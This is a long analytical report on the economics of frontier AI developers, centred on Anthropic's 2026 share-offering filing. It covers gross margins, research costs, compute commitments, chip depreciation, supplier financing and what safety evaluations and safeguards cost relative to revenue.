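Augment Pulse, a newsletter on private companies, called gross margin the number that most separates optimists from pessimists about AI companies. Writing for The Information after the filing, Palazzolo called Anthropic's 85% margin a "reality check for skeptics". The accounts, like Patel's figures, support her against the claim that AI companies lose money on each request. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's total revenue from paying customers would have covered the cost of serving them even if every chip the company paid for had been used to do so.

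On the reported figures, Anthropic's subscribers as a group paid more than they cost to serve, though some heavy users surely cost more than their flat fee. Kahn reported that $13.1bn of the half-year's revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, which leaves about $3.2bn for everything else, mainly subscriptions. Even if, unrealistically, the entire $2.4bn had gone on serving subscribers and none on the usage-based business, subscribers would have brought in a third more than they cost.

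Strauss and O'Reilly, who direct the AI Disclosures Project, criticize Anthropic for not reporting how many tokens it processed for customers, its revenue and cost per token, how much of its contracted capacity suppliers have delivered, or how much is in use. They point out that American rules require oil and gas producers to report how much they produce, the average price they receive and their average production cost per barrel. They want the Securities and Exchange Commission, the regulator that reviews share offerings, to require comparable figures from AI companies, with a common definition of a token.

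This objection is stronger than it may sound, because the same margin can have different causes. Anthropic's serving cost per dollar of revenue fell to about a sixth of its former level in a year. Its average price per token may have held steady while the cost of serving a token fell to a sixth, or customers may have moved to premium models, so that the average price doubled while the cost fell only to a third. The margin is 85% in both cases. But in the second case, if rivals then force the average price back down by half, the margin drops to about 71%. Investors cannot tell which case is closer to the truth without token volumes.

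List prices are a poor substitute for these figures. Sacra lists Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model at $20 per million output tokens. If serving took 15% of that price, it would cost $3, many times what independent hosts seemed to pay in chip rent to serve smaller open models in 2024. But Anthropic charges separately for the text a model reads and discounts reused text. It may also earn quite different margins on different models, so a company-wide average is a weak guide to any one of them.

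The missing figure on capacity matters most for safety spending, because the cost of a safety measure depends on whether extra chips are available. A filter might add 5% to the computing behind every paid request. If Anthropic could have rented the extra chips at its usual cost, the filter would have cost about $120m in the first half of 2026, less than 1% of revenue, and lowered the gross margin from 85.3% to 84.5%. In 2024 the same filter would have cost about 10 cents per dollar of revenue, when the company was already losing 94 cents on each dollar. If no extra chips were available in 2026 and the filter displaced customers, Anthropic would have served nearly 5% fewer requests and lost close to $800m of revenue. It could instead have taken the chips from research, but the accounts don't show what that would have cost.

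## What it costs to develop a model, and why the cost recurs

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about four dollars on research and development for every dollar on serving customers. Conventional software companies also spend more on writing a program than on delivering it, but they can sell the finished program for years. A frontier model costs far more to develop, and its developer may have only a few months to earn the money back.

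### What the money buys

The final training run, which produces the released model, accounts for only a small part of the cost of developing it. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5bn on research compute in 2024. Only about $500m of that paid for the final runs behind released models such as GPT-4.5, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). The rest went on experiments at various scales, artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Nobody outside the company can say how much of it went on runs that failed.

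The $500m is a rough figure. For GPT-4.5, the largest of these models, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The low ends give a total of $130m and the high ends nearly $1.2bn. Even $1.2bn would leave most of the $5bn for other work.

Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research computing when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up 22.6% of that computing at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a guess about one family of video models, and drops to about 12% without that family.

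Development can become more expensive even as the final training run gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) illustrates this by supposing that GPT-4.5 took about $200m of pre-training (learning to predict text) and $2m of further training. With new methods for the second stage, a model could match that performance with only $20m of pre-training. But OpenAI had to run many experiments to make such methods work, and its spending on research compute rose from about $5bn in 2024 to a projected $9bn in 2025.

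Staff and data add to the cost. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates OpenAI's 2025 research and development costs as follows:

| Item | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Research compute | 8.3 |
| Staff, including share awards | 4.6 |
| Data, including payments to human experts | 1.0 |
| Networking and other computing costs | 0.6 |
| Offices and administration | 0.4 |
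| Total | 14.9 |

If final training runs took a tenth of research compute, as they did in 2024, they made up less than 6% of this total. The staff figure is a guess by Sevilla and colleagues, who assigned 60% of OpenAI's staff pay to research because research used roughly 60% of the company's compute.

Wages are the main cost of development at a conventional software company, but Anthropic spends far more on computing. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reported third-quarter spending of $9.9bn on computing and infrastructure and $1.7bn on staff, including $1.1bn of pay in shares. Probably less than a third of the computing served customers, judging by the first-half estimate in Downing (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The other two-thirds would still have cost almost four times as much as staff.

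### Fourfold growth each year

Anthropic spent $433m on computing in 2023. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent nearly $10bn, an annual rate of close to $40bn. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth in computing spending at about fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50bn on computing in 2026, triple its 2025 spending.

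These totals include the cost of serving customers, which at Anthropic has grown more slowly than the rest of the bill.

The cost of a single training run seems to have grown less than people expected. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) cites a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that companies would spend close to $1bn on one run that year and up to $10bn within two years. Epoch AI later estimated that Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost about $500m to train. A safety budget set as a percentage of the final run's cost would therefore miss most of the growth in development spending. A testing budget that doubled every year would still halve each year relative to Anthropic's computing bill.

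### Each model as its own company

Amodei argues that these growing bills make a sound business look unsound. In an August 2025 interview on the podcast Cheeky Pint, he asked listeners to imagine each model as a separate company. In his example, a developer spends $100m training a model in 2023, and the model brings in $200m in 2024. In 2024 the developer also spends $1bn on a second model, which brings in $2bn in 2025. In 2025 it spends $10bn on a third. Amodei's example ends there, and the last row below assumes that the third model also earns twice its cost and that the company then stops training.

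| Year | Revenue from the previous year's model | Spending on the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0 | $0.1bn | −$0.1bn |
| 2024 | $0.2bn | $1bn | −$0.8bn |
| 2025 | $2bn | $10bn | −$8bn |
| 2026 | $20bn | 0 | +$20bn |

The company's losses grow every year until 2026, although each model earns twice what it cost. Over the four years, the company makes a total profit of $11.1bn. If it spent $100bn on a fourth model in 2026, it would lose $80bn that year, and investors would not yet know whether that model would also earn twice its cost.

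For simplicity, Amodei left out the cost of inference. Let R be a model's lifetime revenue divided by its development cost, m the gross margin on that revenue, and g the cost of the next model divided by the cost of this one. Then

- the model pays for itself if m × R > 1;
- the company makes a profit while developing the next one only if m × R > g.

In the table, R is 2, m is 1 and g is 10, so the company doesn't make money even though each model does. With Anthropic's 85% gross margin, m × R would be 1.7, and each model would still earn back its development cost. With OpenAI's 33% margin for 2025, m × R would be 0.66, and each model would lose about a third of its development cost.

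Amodei included inference when he repeated the argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. In that version, a model costs $1bn to train and $1bn to run and brings in $4bn, a profit of $2bn, while the company spends $10bn on its successor. He expects training costs to level off eventually, because computing cannot keep tripling every year in an economy that grows much more slowly. As g falls towards 1, so that each model costs little more to train than the last, the company becomes very profitable. On Cheeky Pint he also allowed that models might stop improving, in which case the last and largest investment would earn nothing.

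*AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* criticizes the example's weak point, its assumption that each model will earn twice its cost even as the cost rises tenfold each time. If open-weight models catch up within six months, a $10bn model may never bring in $20bn.

### The test on GPT-5

Sevilla and colleagues tested Amodei's claim on OpenAI's GPT-5. Since OpenAI's finances are known only for the company as a whole, they counted everything it sold while GPT-5 was its flagship, from 7 August to 11 December 2025. They estimated revenue over those four months at about $6bn and inference costs at about $4bn. That left a gross profit of around $2bn, or roughly 30% of revenue. Spending on staff, marketing and administration used up nearly all of that profit.

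To estimate the development cost, Sevilla and colleagues assumed that work on GPT-5 began after OpenAI released o3 in April. OpenAI spent about $5bn on research and development between then and August, so GPT-5 recovered only about two-fifths of its development cost before a successor replaced it. These figures reflect corrections made in March 2026, when Sevilla and colleagues raised their estimate of inference costs and took the computing for free users out of marketing costs.

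Free users account for about half of the $4bn. If OpenAI treated serving them as a form of advertising, GPT-5's gross profit would be about $4bn, still short of $5bn. The April starting date is harder to defend. Earlier reasoning models contributed to GPT-5, which suggests a higher cost, but some of the research done that spring and summer will also have helped later models, which suggests a lower one. Sevilla and colleagues say there is no clean way to assign research to one model.

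They also tried including GPT-5.2, GPT-5's December successor, which brought the combined gross profit by early March to about $4bn, against development costs of more than $7bn. They thought three more months of sales might be enough to break even. Amodei's argument therefore failed for GPT-5 mainly because the model had so little time to earn back its cost. At the same monthly profit, GPT-5 would have paid for itself in about ten months.

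Anthropic's accounts for 2026 fit the pattern Amodei described much better. Using figures from The Information, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1bn on research compute, $2.7bn on inference, and $2.9bn on staff and everything else in 2025. Its costs apart from inference were therefore about $7bn. In the following six months, Anthropic made a gross profit of $13.9bn, nearly twice that amount. Adding half of the research spending from those six months, to allow for models released during them, brings the development cost to about $12bn. That is less than the gross profit, but more than the roughly $9bn left after sales and administration. Anthropic still made an operating loss for the half-year because it spent $9.7bn on research, much of it presumably for later models.

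OpenAI's recent losses do not show whether its models now earn back their cost. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reported an operating loss of $10.9bn for the third quarter of 2026, up from $10.1bn in the second, even though revenue had risen by around 50%. A company would report losses like these if its models never earned back their cost, or if they were profitable but their successors cost much more to develop.

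### How long a model keeps its customers

A model loses its value when customers can get something better, or something as good for less. Its weights do not wear out with use, whereas the lining of a blast furnace erodes until the owner has to replace it.

A frontier model can lose its lead quickly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months, according to Sevilla and colleagues, who compare frontier models to "rapidly-depreciating infrastructure". Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models in October 2026 performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

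Prices also fall quickly. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a newly reached level of performance drops by 66% a quarter, which implies that customers pay only about 12% of the original price after six months. Anthropic's filing is more direct evidence of pressure on prices, though the effect is smaller. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600m, or 3.5% of the third-quarter total. Nolan suggests that cheaper rival models may have been one reason.

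However, customers don't all leave at once when a developer falls behind. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's weaker third quarter partly to users' dislike of several of its Opus models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra, but Nolan reported that Anthropic's revenue still grew by 47% that quarter, down from 144% the quarter before. This is weak evidence about how long an old model would keep its customers, since Anthropic kept releasing new ones.

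The monthly cost of replacing a model depends on how long it sells. A $5bn model costs about $140m a month to replace if it sells for three years, and $1.25bn a month if it sells for four months. Under the second test from the start of the report, development therefore resembles replacing plant more than writing software once, although a model lasts for months and a steelworks for decades. The developer keeps some of its investment, because it can reuse its methods, data and code for the next model. Evaluations carry over less well, so a company that replaced its flagship every four months would have to test a new one three times a year.

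Amodei prefers to compare model development to drug development, in which a company uses the income from one drug to develop ten more. But a patent protects a successful drug from copies for years, and no patent stops a rival from training a better model.

### Why a bigger market does not spread the cost

Development need not become less of a burden as the market grows, even though each model has more customers to pay for it. The economist John Sutton explained why in his 1991 book *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*. He distinguished sunk costs that technology imposes, such as the price of the smallest efficient salt works, from endogenous sunk costs, which firms choose, such as advertising or research.

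A simple version of his model shows the difference. Let customers spend a total of S, and let each of N equal firms earn S ÷ N² before paying its sunk cost, F. If technology fixes F, new firms enter until S ÷ N² = F, which gives

N = √(S ÷ F).

A market 100 times larger then has room for ten times as many firms, and each still pays the same F.

Now suppose that firms can spend more to improve their products, that customers pay in proportion to quality, and that a 1% improvement takes β% more spending. Firms raise their spending until a further increase would no longer pay, and newcomers enter until they could expect no profit. The result is

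(N − 1)² ÷ N = β ÷ 2.

Market size, S, no longer appears in the formula, so a larger market supports no more firms than a smaller one. Each firm still spends S ÷ N², so if the market grows tenfold, so does each firm's spending on quality. The market has room for two firms if β is 1 and four if β is 4.5.

Amodei's account of demand fits the lower number. He said on Cheeky Pint that when a company spends ten times more on a model, a pharmaceutical customer often finds the result worth about ten times as much, which corresponds to a β of 1. But he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he expects three or four firms, as in cloud computing. He attributes the small number to the huge cost of entry, and he also thinks models differ in style and strengths. The formula omits these differences, which could make room for an extra firm or two. Sutton's theory adds that entry is so expensive partly because existing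 firms keep raising the amount a newcomer has to spend.

Recent growth is consistent with the theory. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30bn to $105bn between the start of 2026 and August, according to Epoch AI (2026), while their computing bills were growing three- or fourfold a year. Dylan Patel explained the mechanism on the Dwarkesh Podcast, saying that a company that earns $50 from $10 of inference capacity can spend the whole profit on training. This growth doesn't prove the theory, since a company with more customers needs more chips anyway.

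Imitation could weaken the effect. Sutton's result requires that a firm can win customers by outspending its rivals on quality, and a firm gains less from this if rivals can soon copy the improvement. Denain and Wu point out that a follower can skip many of the experiments a leader had to pay for. They cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on them. But imitation mostly threatens older levels of ability, so it also gives leaders a reason to move on to the next level.

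If Sutton's theory applies, market growth alone will not leave more money for safety. A company that spends its extra revenue on testing while its rivals spend theirs on better models risks losing the customers who brought in that revenue.

### Could a company stop training?

Excluding its $9.7bn of research spending, Anthropic's operating loss of $0.7bn for the first half of 2026 becomes a profit of $9bn, or 55% of revenue. Stopping research would have saved less than $9.7bn, because the company would still have owed rent on its research chips unless it could use them to serve customers or find someone else to take them.

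The usual reply is that the profit would not last. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, told Amodei that a company that stopped training would "make profit for two months" and then lose its margins, because it would no longer have the best model. Amodei agreed that a company serving only its current models would fall behind and lose demand. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing to mean that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use its models to automate the research behind their successors.

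How much a company could earn after it stopped training models depends on how fast its customers left. Anthropic's gross profit in early 2026 averaged about $2.3bn a month. If that halved every six months, the total would be roughly $20bn before overheads. If it halved every two months, the total would be about $7bn, half of what Anthropic earned in six months while it was still training. No frontier company has stopped training, so both rates are guesses, but the third quarter of 2026 suggests that two months is too pessimistic for a company whose customers are mostly businesses.

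Amodei thinks there is a limit to how much training is worth paying for. He said that raising research from 50% to 70% of a company's computing makes the next model only about 1.4 times larger, and that each further dollar improves the model less. He therefore expects companies to settle on using something like half of their computing for research. He argued that such a company would be profitable if its gross margin were above 50% and it had predicted demand correctly.

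The argument against stopping depends on at least one rival continuing to train new models. If every developer stopped at once, customers would have no better model to switch to, and the existing models could earn money for much longer. Developers of open-weight models would have to stop too. Otherwise they could catch up within months, and independent hosts would then sell similar answers for little more than the cost of renting the chips.

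## Computing capacity that must be paid for whether or not it is used

A company that stopped training would still owe rent on its research chips. How much it would owe, and for how long, depends on contracts it signed well before the chips arrived.

### Ordering chips before the customers exist

Anthropic typically contracts for computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Strauss and O'Reilly, which is a long time for a company growing this fast. Its revenue rose from $1.4bn in the third quarter of 2025 to $17.0bn a year later. Even a forecast of sixfold growth, which would be very bold for most companies, would have predicted only about half of that revenue.

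According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic loses customers to competitors if it orders too little computing capacity, and may not earn enough to pay for its order if it orders too much. He said the company plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, one it expects to beat about nine times in ten. So far it has tended to order too little. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic admits in its filing that it has underestimated its computing needs in the past. It fills the gap by renting at short notice, which costs much more.

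### Cloud contracts, leases and owned data centres

The type of contract determines who loses money when chips stand idle.

| Arrangement | Who pays for idle chips | Who has the chips afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing by the hour | Cloud company | Cloud company |
| Cloud contract with a minimum payment | AI company, until the contract ends | Cloud company |
| Equipment lease | AI company, until the lease ends | The leasing company |
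| Owned data centre | AI company | AI company |

In a cloud contract, the cloud company buys the chips, houses them and rents them out. A minimum payment moves the risk of idle chips to the customer for a few years. After that, the cloud company has to find another use for the aging chips.

Under an equipment lease, the AI company rents particular machines and needs somewhere to put them. In Anthropic's version, called Anthropic Direct, partners find the land and power and run the buildings, while Anthropic leases the chips. Anthropic commits to the building first and chooses the chips later, when it knows more about what it needs. Its chip leases with Broadcom last five years, but Global Data Center Hub found that some power and facility contracts last 20, with payments that rise each year and no cap on the fuel costs that Anthropic must cover. If Anthropic returned its chips after five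 years, it could still have to pay for power for another 15.

A company that owns its data centres, as Meta largely does, carries all of these risks itself. It can also keep an old chip running for as long as the chip is useful.

Anthropic owns very little property and equipment. It spent $482m on them in the first half of 2026, about 3% of revenue, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4bn of leases that had not yet started. An investor who looked only at capital spending could easily mistake it for a software company.

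### What Anthropic owes

The 10 November amendment to Anthropic's filing puts the company's purchase and lease obligations at $900.9bn, most of it for computing. According to a timetable in EconoTimes, about $70.7bn falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. About $381bn more falls due by the end of 2030, an average of about $117bn a year. Nearly all of the rest, about $449bn, falls due between 2031 and 2045, an average of only $30bn a year.

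The payments are therefore heaviest in the years up to 2030. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent 58 cents on computing for each dollar of revenue. To keep that ratio while paying $117bn a year for computing, it would need about $200bn of annual revenue, three times its third-quarter rate.

Some of these obligations could lapse. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, examined the previous amendment, which put the total at $895.4bn. About $213.8bn of that carries termination rights or depends on conditions, such as a supplier's ability to raise money or obtain permits. For example, $34.9bn of a commitment to the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda cannot secure a lease on its facility. The remaining $682bn or so, 76% of the total, has no such terms. Most of the flexible part is also due years from now, and it made up only $4.3bn of the $69.8bn listed as due within 12 months.

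The size of a contract is a poor guide to how much of it is binding. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) put Anthropic's deals with SpaceX at up to $120.5bn through 2029. But Cape Fear Advisors found that either side can end them on 90 days' notice once initial periods expire in January and March 2027. At about $3.1bn a month, Anthropic would then be committed to paying only about $9bn at any time.

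Anthropic's first public filing, in October, left the overall figure blank, so journalists added up different parts of the filing and reported smaller totals. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counted seven contracts and found that 70% of their value was non-cancellable. That is close to the 76% above, though the two shares cover different sets of contracts.

| Total | What it covers | Reported by |
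|---|---|---|
| $441bn | The non-cancellable part of seven contracts | Tully |
| $475bn | Cloud computing from the main partners | Kahn |
| $542bn to $567bn | $417bn of contracts, plus an estimate for Google's TPU chips in 2028–2031 | Forlini |
| $630bn | All seven contracts | Tully |
| $750bn | Cloud computing and chip leases | Kahn |
| $895.4bn | All purchases and leases, 2 November amendment | Rijo |
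| $900.9bn | All purchases and leases, 10 November amendment | EconoTimes |

Forlini's total is a different kind of figure from the others, because Anthropic leaves the TPU estimate out of its own table of commitments. Global Data Center Hub lists $265.6bn of minimum purchases, the $321.4bn of leases and about $245bn of agreements made after June. These add up to about $832bn, but they overlap, so they are only a rough check on the official total.

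### Customers who can leave

Anthropic's customers have promised it far less. Kahn reported that many of them can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic's commercial terms, which the website ConductAtlas quotes, let a customer end the agreement at any time with notice, while Anthropic must give 30 days' notice. In June 2026 the company had about $10.8bn of contracted future revenue, less than two months of sales at the third-quarter rate. It now offers discounts to businesses that commit to minimum spending over several years.

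So far, Anthropic's existing customers have increased their spending. Rijo reported net revenue retention of about 900%, which means they were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before. According to Nolan, Anthropic also had $146.6bn in cash at the end of September, counting an unused credit line. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that its share offering had closed with the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or $93.5bn before fees. A small part of that money probably went to existing shareholders. Without any revenue, the two sums together would cover Anthropic's commitments for nearly two and a half years, but not wages as well.

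When capacity is fixed, the cost of turning customers away for safety reasons depends on whether others are waiting to use it. Anthropic estimated that customers who had violated its usage policy brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7bn to $2.3bn. If it bans such customers while others are waiting, it loses little because the others can take their place. If nobody is waiting, it loses the revenue and saves almost nothing on chips.

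### From a profit to a loss in one quarter

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's computing costs rose 64% and its revenue rose 144%. In the third quarter, computing costs rose 77% and revenue rose only 47%. The first-quarter figures below are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

| $ billion | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
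| Computing and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| All other operating costs | 3.0 | 5.0 | 7.7 |
| Operating result | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 |

For each extra dollar of revenue, Anthropic spent an extra 32 cents on computing in the second quarter and an extra 80 cents in the third.

If the cost of serving customers, about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, varies with sales and all other costs are fixed for the quarter, Anthropic's second-quarter operating leverage was about 10, closer to the invented airline's 14 than to the software seller's 3. At that leverage, a 10% fall in revenue would have wiped out the quarter's $974m profit.

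By the same arithmetic, the 47% growth that followed should have raised profit to about $5.6bn, but Anthropic made an operating loss of $567m. The arithmetic of operating leverage holds only while fixed costs stay constant, and Anthropic's rose steeply as new capacity arrived. Extra revenue from existing chips is very profitable, but a company soon needs more chips to keep growing.

Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on $5.0bn of short-term computing and a $2.0bn charge for matching its employees' charitable donations with company shares. The donation charge used no cash and was unrelated to the cost of AI. Without that charge, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4bn, which is more than in the second quarter but about the same share of revenue.

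The $5.0bn is the entire bill for short-term computing. It overstates the extra cost, because Anthropic would have paid a good part of that sum for similar chips under long contracts. Its adjusted operating margin, which excludes donations and pay in shares, is a better guide. Nolan reported that this margin fell from 19% to 15%, which Anthropic attributes mainly to short-term computing. Four percentage points on $17bn of revenue is about $700m, roughly a third of the donation charge.

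### How far Anthropic resembles an airline

Strauss and O'Reilly compare Anthropic to an airline that leases its aircraft. The airline starts paying when the planes arrive, whether or not passengers fill them, and its profit depends on selling enough seats at high enough fares. The second-quarter accounts fit that description well.

The comparison is weaker when demand falls. An empty seat earns nothing, but Anthropic can give a spare chip to its researchers or to the staff who run evaluations. Serving paying customers accounted for no more than 27% of its computing bill in the first half of 2026. If a fifth of their demand disappeared, only about 5% of its capacity would need other work. Forlini describes software that Anthropic built to assign work across four families of chips, which should make such moves easier. Reassigning the chips would not replace the lost revenue, however, and Anthropic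 would still have to pay its suppliers.

A standard formula for ordering stock shows how much this second use matters. Let c be the cost of a unit of capacity ordered in advance, s the price of renting one at the last minute, and v the value of an unsold unit to researchers. A company that always rents enough to serve everyone spends least if it orders until

chance of running short = (c − v) ÷ (s − v).

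Let c be $1 and s be $2.50, roughly the premium that Patel's figures imply for SpaceX's ready-built capacity. If unsold capacity is worthless, like an empty airline seat, the company should accept a 40% chance of running short. If its researchers get 70 cents of value from each spare unit, it should order enough to cut that chance to 17%. An AI company with plenty of research to do should therefore commit to more capacity than it would if spare capacity were worthless, so it will owe more if sales disappoint. The formula leaves out the danger of bankruptcy, and that danger is why Amodei plans for slow growth.

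A fast-growing AI company can also fill spare capacity sooner than an airline can. If customers' use of its chips grew 47% a quarter, as Anthropic's revenue recently did, a company with one-fifth of its chips idle would have them all in use in less than two months. An airline with one-fifth of its seats empty and traffic growing 4% a year would need almost six years. But a company usually has spare chips because growth has slowed, and Anthropic says it expects its own growth rate to decline.

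### How long a chip earns money

Owners of chips also have to guess how long the chips will stay useful. Accountants spread a machine's cost over its expected life, a practice called depreciation. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip with a four-year life, which adds $10,000 a year to its owner's reported expenses. If the owner assumes eight years instead, the annual expense halves and reported profit rises, although the chip and its price are the same.

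The investor Michael Burry thinks the largest technology companies overestimate the useful life of their computing hardware. He estimates that they will understate depreciation by about $176bn between 2026 and 2028. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replies that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer.

The chips seem durable. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, notes that cloud companies retired several older models after seven to nine years, while their accounts assume about six and pessimists say three. Zeoli also corrects a widely quoted failure rate of 9% a year, which comes from Meta's records of training on 16,384 H100 chips. Meta counted interruptions to the work, which don't always mean a chip has to be replaced, since a restart fixes most memory errors. At a research cluster called Delta, operators replaced 0.36% of one type of Nvidia chip a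 year and 0.82% of the newer H100s, but these rates are based on only six replacements in total.

Durability does not settle the argument, because a working chip can still earn too little to justify its electricity. Rental prices are better evidence of whether it earns enough. Duprey (2026) argues in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* that the prices customers still pay for older chips count against Burry. At October's price of $2.74 an hour, an H100 rented all year brings in about $24,000 before power and other costs, more than twice the yearly charge in Rajgopal's example. But customers were paying that price during a shortage, and older chips will lose their customers first when it ends.

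Even an accurate estimate of a chip's life can give misleading profits. Zeoli points out that a chip earns most of its money early. If its income falls by 30% a year over six years, it earns 58% of the total in the first two, when its owner has recorded only a third of its cost. In *Hyperscaler depreciation*, Cooper (2026) finds the companies' estimates reasonable but criticises American rules for applying a changed estimate only to future years. If the owner of the $40,000 chip decides after two years that it will last eight years in total, the remaining $20,000 is spread over six years, and the yearly charge drops from $10,000 to $3,333. Had the owner assumed eight years from the start, the yearly charge would have been $5,000.

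For now, this dispute is mostly about the accounts of Anthropic's suppliers, but it also affects the rent Anthropic pays. Ignoring interest, the owner of a $40,000 chip needs about $13,300 a year to recover its cost in three years, or about $6,700 a year to recover it in six. With a five-year lease, Anthropic also has to keep paying for chips that may be outdated after three years.

### Who has borrowed the money

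Cloud companies and other suppliers have to buy chips and construct buildings long before rent covers the cost, and many borrow to do it. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic acknowledges in its amended filing that some of its suppliers depend on outside financing or on another company's credit.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one such arrangement, a $34.5bn loan for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. Investors lend to a company set up solely to buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's rent repays the loan. Broadcom, which benefits from the sale of the chips, has promised to cover losses on $30bn of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29bn. Lenders of the other $4.5bn have no such protection and are repaid last, so they charge 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt.

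If Anthropic stopped paying while the whole loan was outstanding, and the chips sold for $15bn, the protected lenders would receive that $15bn and another $15bn from Broadcom. The unprotected lenders would lose everything. Google provides similar support for the rent on five data centres, which developers are building for Anthropic's use with $15.2bn of debt.

Broadcom also lends to Anthropic. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes notes worth up to $42bn that fund Anthropic's chip rent, with interest added to the debt instead of paid in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65bn.

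Outsiders have trouble following these connections. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 relationships, only four of which both sides named. Those missing from the prospectus included Anthropic's commitment of about $11.6bn to the cloud company Akamai.

Epoch AI concluded in August that a lack of finance was unlikely to be the first limit on the growth of computing. Lenders had provided nearly $50bn for a project that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9bn. By November, Anthropic was warning investors that suppliers who lost their financing might deliver capacity late, at a higher price or not at all. Elon Musk wrote in October that debt markets had almost closed to companies that depend on AI data centres, but his company SpaceX competes with many of them. Anthropic's warning is compatible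 with Epoch AI's view, since lenders who were eager early in the year can still pull back later.

Anthropic's suppliers and their lenders therefore own most of the chips, buildings and power plants. Under its long contracts, though, Anthropic has the same problem as a steelmaker, because it must keep the capacity busy or pay for it to sit idle. The suppliers and lenders take on that problem if Anthropic cannot pay, or when a lease ends before the equipment has earned back its cost.

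The SpaceX deals divide the risk differently. SpaceX received $5.0bn, or 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue, from one unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. Once either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, SpaceX will bear most of the risk of the chips sitting idle. Anthropic pays a premium for such capacity partly because chips are scarce and partly for the freedom to stop paying, which is worth more to a company that may need to hold back a model.

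## What evaluations, red-teaming and safeguards cost

Long contracts fix most of a frontier company's computing bill in advance, but the company still chooses how much of that computing goes to safety. The cost of evaluations, red-teaming and safety research is fixed for each model or each year, while the cost of a safeguard grows with use of the model.

### How growth changes the burden

For a programme with a fixed cost F at a company with revenue R,

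share of revenue = F ÷ R.

A hypothetical $100m testing programme would cost 10% of $1bn in revenue, but 0.3% of $33.2bn, which was about Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

For a safeguard that raises the cost of serving customers by a fraction h at a company with gross margin m,

gross margin lost = h × (1 − m).

A company with margin m spends 1 − m serving each dollar of revenue, and a safeguard with overhead h adds h times that amount. A 5% overhead therefore lowers the margin by 0.75 percentage points at Anthropic's 85% margin and by 3.35 points at the 33% reported for OpenAI in 2025. The reduction doesn't depend on total revenue, so a filter becomes easier to afford when the margin rises or the filter gets cheaper, but not through growth alone.

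The two costs are equal when F = h × (1 − m) × R. At an 85% margin, a 5% safeguard costs as much as the $100m testing programme once revenue reaches $13.3bn. A 1% safeguard costs that much only at revenue of $66.7bn, close to Anthropic's annual rate in the third quarter. Testing is therefore the bigger cost concern for a small developer, but filtering overtakes it as revenue grows. Both formulas assume that the company can get more chips at its usual cost, so they understate the burden when chips are scarce.

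### Running the tests

Most published prices for evaluations come from tests of ability, such as fixing software or using websites. Safety evaluations work in much the same way, with an agent attempting many tasks and a program or person scoring the results, so these prices are a fair guide to their computing costs.

The cost of running an evaluation varies widely. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports an average of $13 per evaluation for its cheapest benchmark, and estimates $20,000 for running Claude Opus 4.1 on a web-browsing benchmark, which the researchers decided not to do. One pass of a frontier model through SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, costs several hundred dollars according to *EarlyEval* (2026), and *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost had reached thousands of dollars for some models.

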